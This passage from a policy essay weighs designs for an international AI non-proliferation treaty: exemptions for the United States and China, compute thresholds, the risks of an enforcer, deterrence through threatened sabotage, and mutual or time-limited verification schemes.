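Defenders also reply that the United States and China have every reason to keep control of their own systems, because they would probably suffer first. This is true, but each also has a reason to hurry. Anthropic is a small-scale example. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relates AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had abandoned its promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change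 as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company has more influence on safety if it stays at the frontier. A government could make the same argument for keeping its country at the frontier.

The other reply is that an enforcer would hold back third countries and so give the leaders more time to be careful, which would make *a* negative in the formula. But third countries have little effect on the pace, since they train almost none of the frontier models. The pressure to move fast comes from the exempt powers, whose best public models were about three months apart in December.

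### Whether a fixed line could hold

The NPT could define its exempt states with a single date because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI treaty would need another test, such as what a country's models can do or how much computing power it has, or it could list the exempt countries by name.

An exemption based on AI capability would quickly go out of date. If open-weight models stay three to ten months behind the leading models, people in many countries will soon be able to download most of the capabilities that set the exempt states apart when they signed. The NPT took 20 months to enter into force after it opened for signature, which is longer than that lag.

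Computing power is easier to measure, but it grows so fast that other countries would soon pass a fixed threshold. World capacity has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. A country with half of China's computing power that grew at this rate would reach China's present level in about seven months and could then claim the same exemption. The treaty could prevent this with a cut-off date, which would deny latecomers the exemption, as happened to India after its 1974 test. They might find it harder than India did to stay outside the treaty, since India could build its own reactors but almost no country can make advanced AI chips alone.

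Naming the two countries would be the most durable choice. The gap between the United States and the rest of the world has recently grown, and no third country is close to either power in training frontier models.

Even if the list of exempt states stayed the same, the exemption would cover different systems over time. When the NPT exempted the five nuclear-weapon states, other governments had a fair idea of what they were tolerating. An AI exemption signed in 2027 would cover whatever the two powers built in 2030, including systems with abilities that nobody had tested when the treaty was written. The risk could therefore become much larger than the one governments accepted when they signed.

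### Lasting dominance and a dangerous enforcer

An exemption might also let two countries pull permanently ahead. Giving up nuclear weapons did not stop Japan and West Germany from growing rich, but a limit on advanced AI would hold a country back more, because AI is useful in business and science as well as in war. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the computing power used per training run grew at that rate in exempt countries while everyone else stayed at a fixed ceiling, the exempt countries would be using about 39 times as much per run after four years.

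The exempt powers could share the benefits by selling access to their models, much as the NPT promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. But a seller can cut off access, as the United States did when it stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear plant. Open-weight models would give other countries more independence. A rule against publishing dangerous models would limit their spread, but it would also take away the strongest open-weight models and so strengthen the exempt powers' dominance.

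Inspecting every country also carries a risk. To stop a training run in the United States or China against the government's will, an enforcer would need either more force than those countries have or complete control over their supply of chips. Whoever gained control of that enforcer could shut down every rival's AI and keep their own.

Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the enforcer's powers narrow. It could count chips and check training runs without having any models or large data centres of its own, and member states could decide together on any penalty. The IAEA works roughly like this. Such an enforcer would be fairly safe, but it could not coerce the two countries that matter most, so they would have to restrain each other.

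### Deterrence in place of inspection

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals could already sabotage the project, and would. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could bomb the data centres as a last resort.

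Because every state knows this, none should expect such a bid to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. They also want the great powers to keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists and rogue states. Under this plan, the leading powers answer to each other, and most of the non-proliferation effort is directed at everyone else.

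The proposal has an advantage over a plain exemption because it puts some pressure on the countries where loss of control is most likely to begin, without requiring them to admit inspectors or creating a body stronger than they are.

Its critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that intelligence agencies could easily miss a breakthrough that came from better methods rather than a huge new data centre, or see one where none existed. A government would have to strike first, on its own judgement of how far a rival's research had gone, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage might also only delay the developer, who could keep copies of its models elsewhere. Bombing a nuclear-armed country could start a far worse war.

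Evidence from 2026 supports the doubt about whether rivals can see each other's AI progress. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR concluded only that crossing the early warning threshold was "plausible". A foreign government relying on spies would usually know less than METR when deciding whether to attack. Deterrence would be safer if rivals could inspect each other and rule out false alarms.

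### Designs between exemption and full inspection

#### Mutual verification

The United States and China could inspect each other while the enforcer covered everyone else. By Epoch AI's estimate, this would raise the covered share of computing power from 18 percent to nearly all, apart from hidden sites. Each power would get information about its main rival in return for giving that rival access, as under New START.

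The exchange would be uneven, because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China and would have more to reveal. Other countries would also have to trust the two powers not to overlook each other's violations. Brazil and Argentina have a better arrangement. They inspect each other through a joint agency, but the IAEA also draws its own conclusions. In an AI version, the enforcer's staff could join every American and Chinese inspection.

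The dialogue that the U.S. and China set up in September is far from this, though the two governments will need a channel for incidents if they are ever to discuss a suspicious training run. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they were due to meet by November.

#### Equal limits, different inspections

A treaty could instead set the same ceiling for everyone and vary only how inspectors check compliance. Inspectors would visit ordinary data centres, while military ones might have sealed instruments that show only whether the site is within the limit. The Trilateral Initiative's devices for warhead plutonium followed the same principle.

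Some checks would not require entry. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), engineers are working on ways to verify a chip's location remotely, which American policymakers want in order to catch smugglers. Such checks could show that a military site still held the chips on its register, but not what they were computing.

This design deals with loss of control better than an exemption does, because a dangerous run would be illegal wherever it happened. It also removes the open inequality of the NPT, though countries with many military sites would still face lighter checks. But governments would have to trust instruments that do not yet exist in a form both sides accept.

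#### Exemptions that expire

If the two powers refused both arrangements, other governments could grant them an exemption for a limited time. The NPT shows why the exemption's terms should guard against indefinite extension. The treaty was originally due to last 25 years, which gave the non-nuclear-weapon states a chance to demand disarmament in exchange for renewing it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely and lost most of that leverage.

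An AI exemption would have to be much shorter. If chip sales kept growing at their present rate, the computing power sold each quarter would increase about a hundredfold over a five-year exemption. By then the exempt powers might be strong enough to ignore the deadline. A term of a year or two would carry less risk, especially if inspections began automatically unless the other members voted to renew the exemption.

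The treaty could also end the exemption when a model reached a particular level of ability. The exempt government should not decide alone when that had happened, and an outside evaluator would need access to unreleased models to decide. Even a temporary exemption from the enforcer's limits would therefore require some inspection from the first day.
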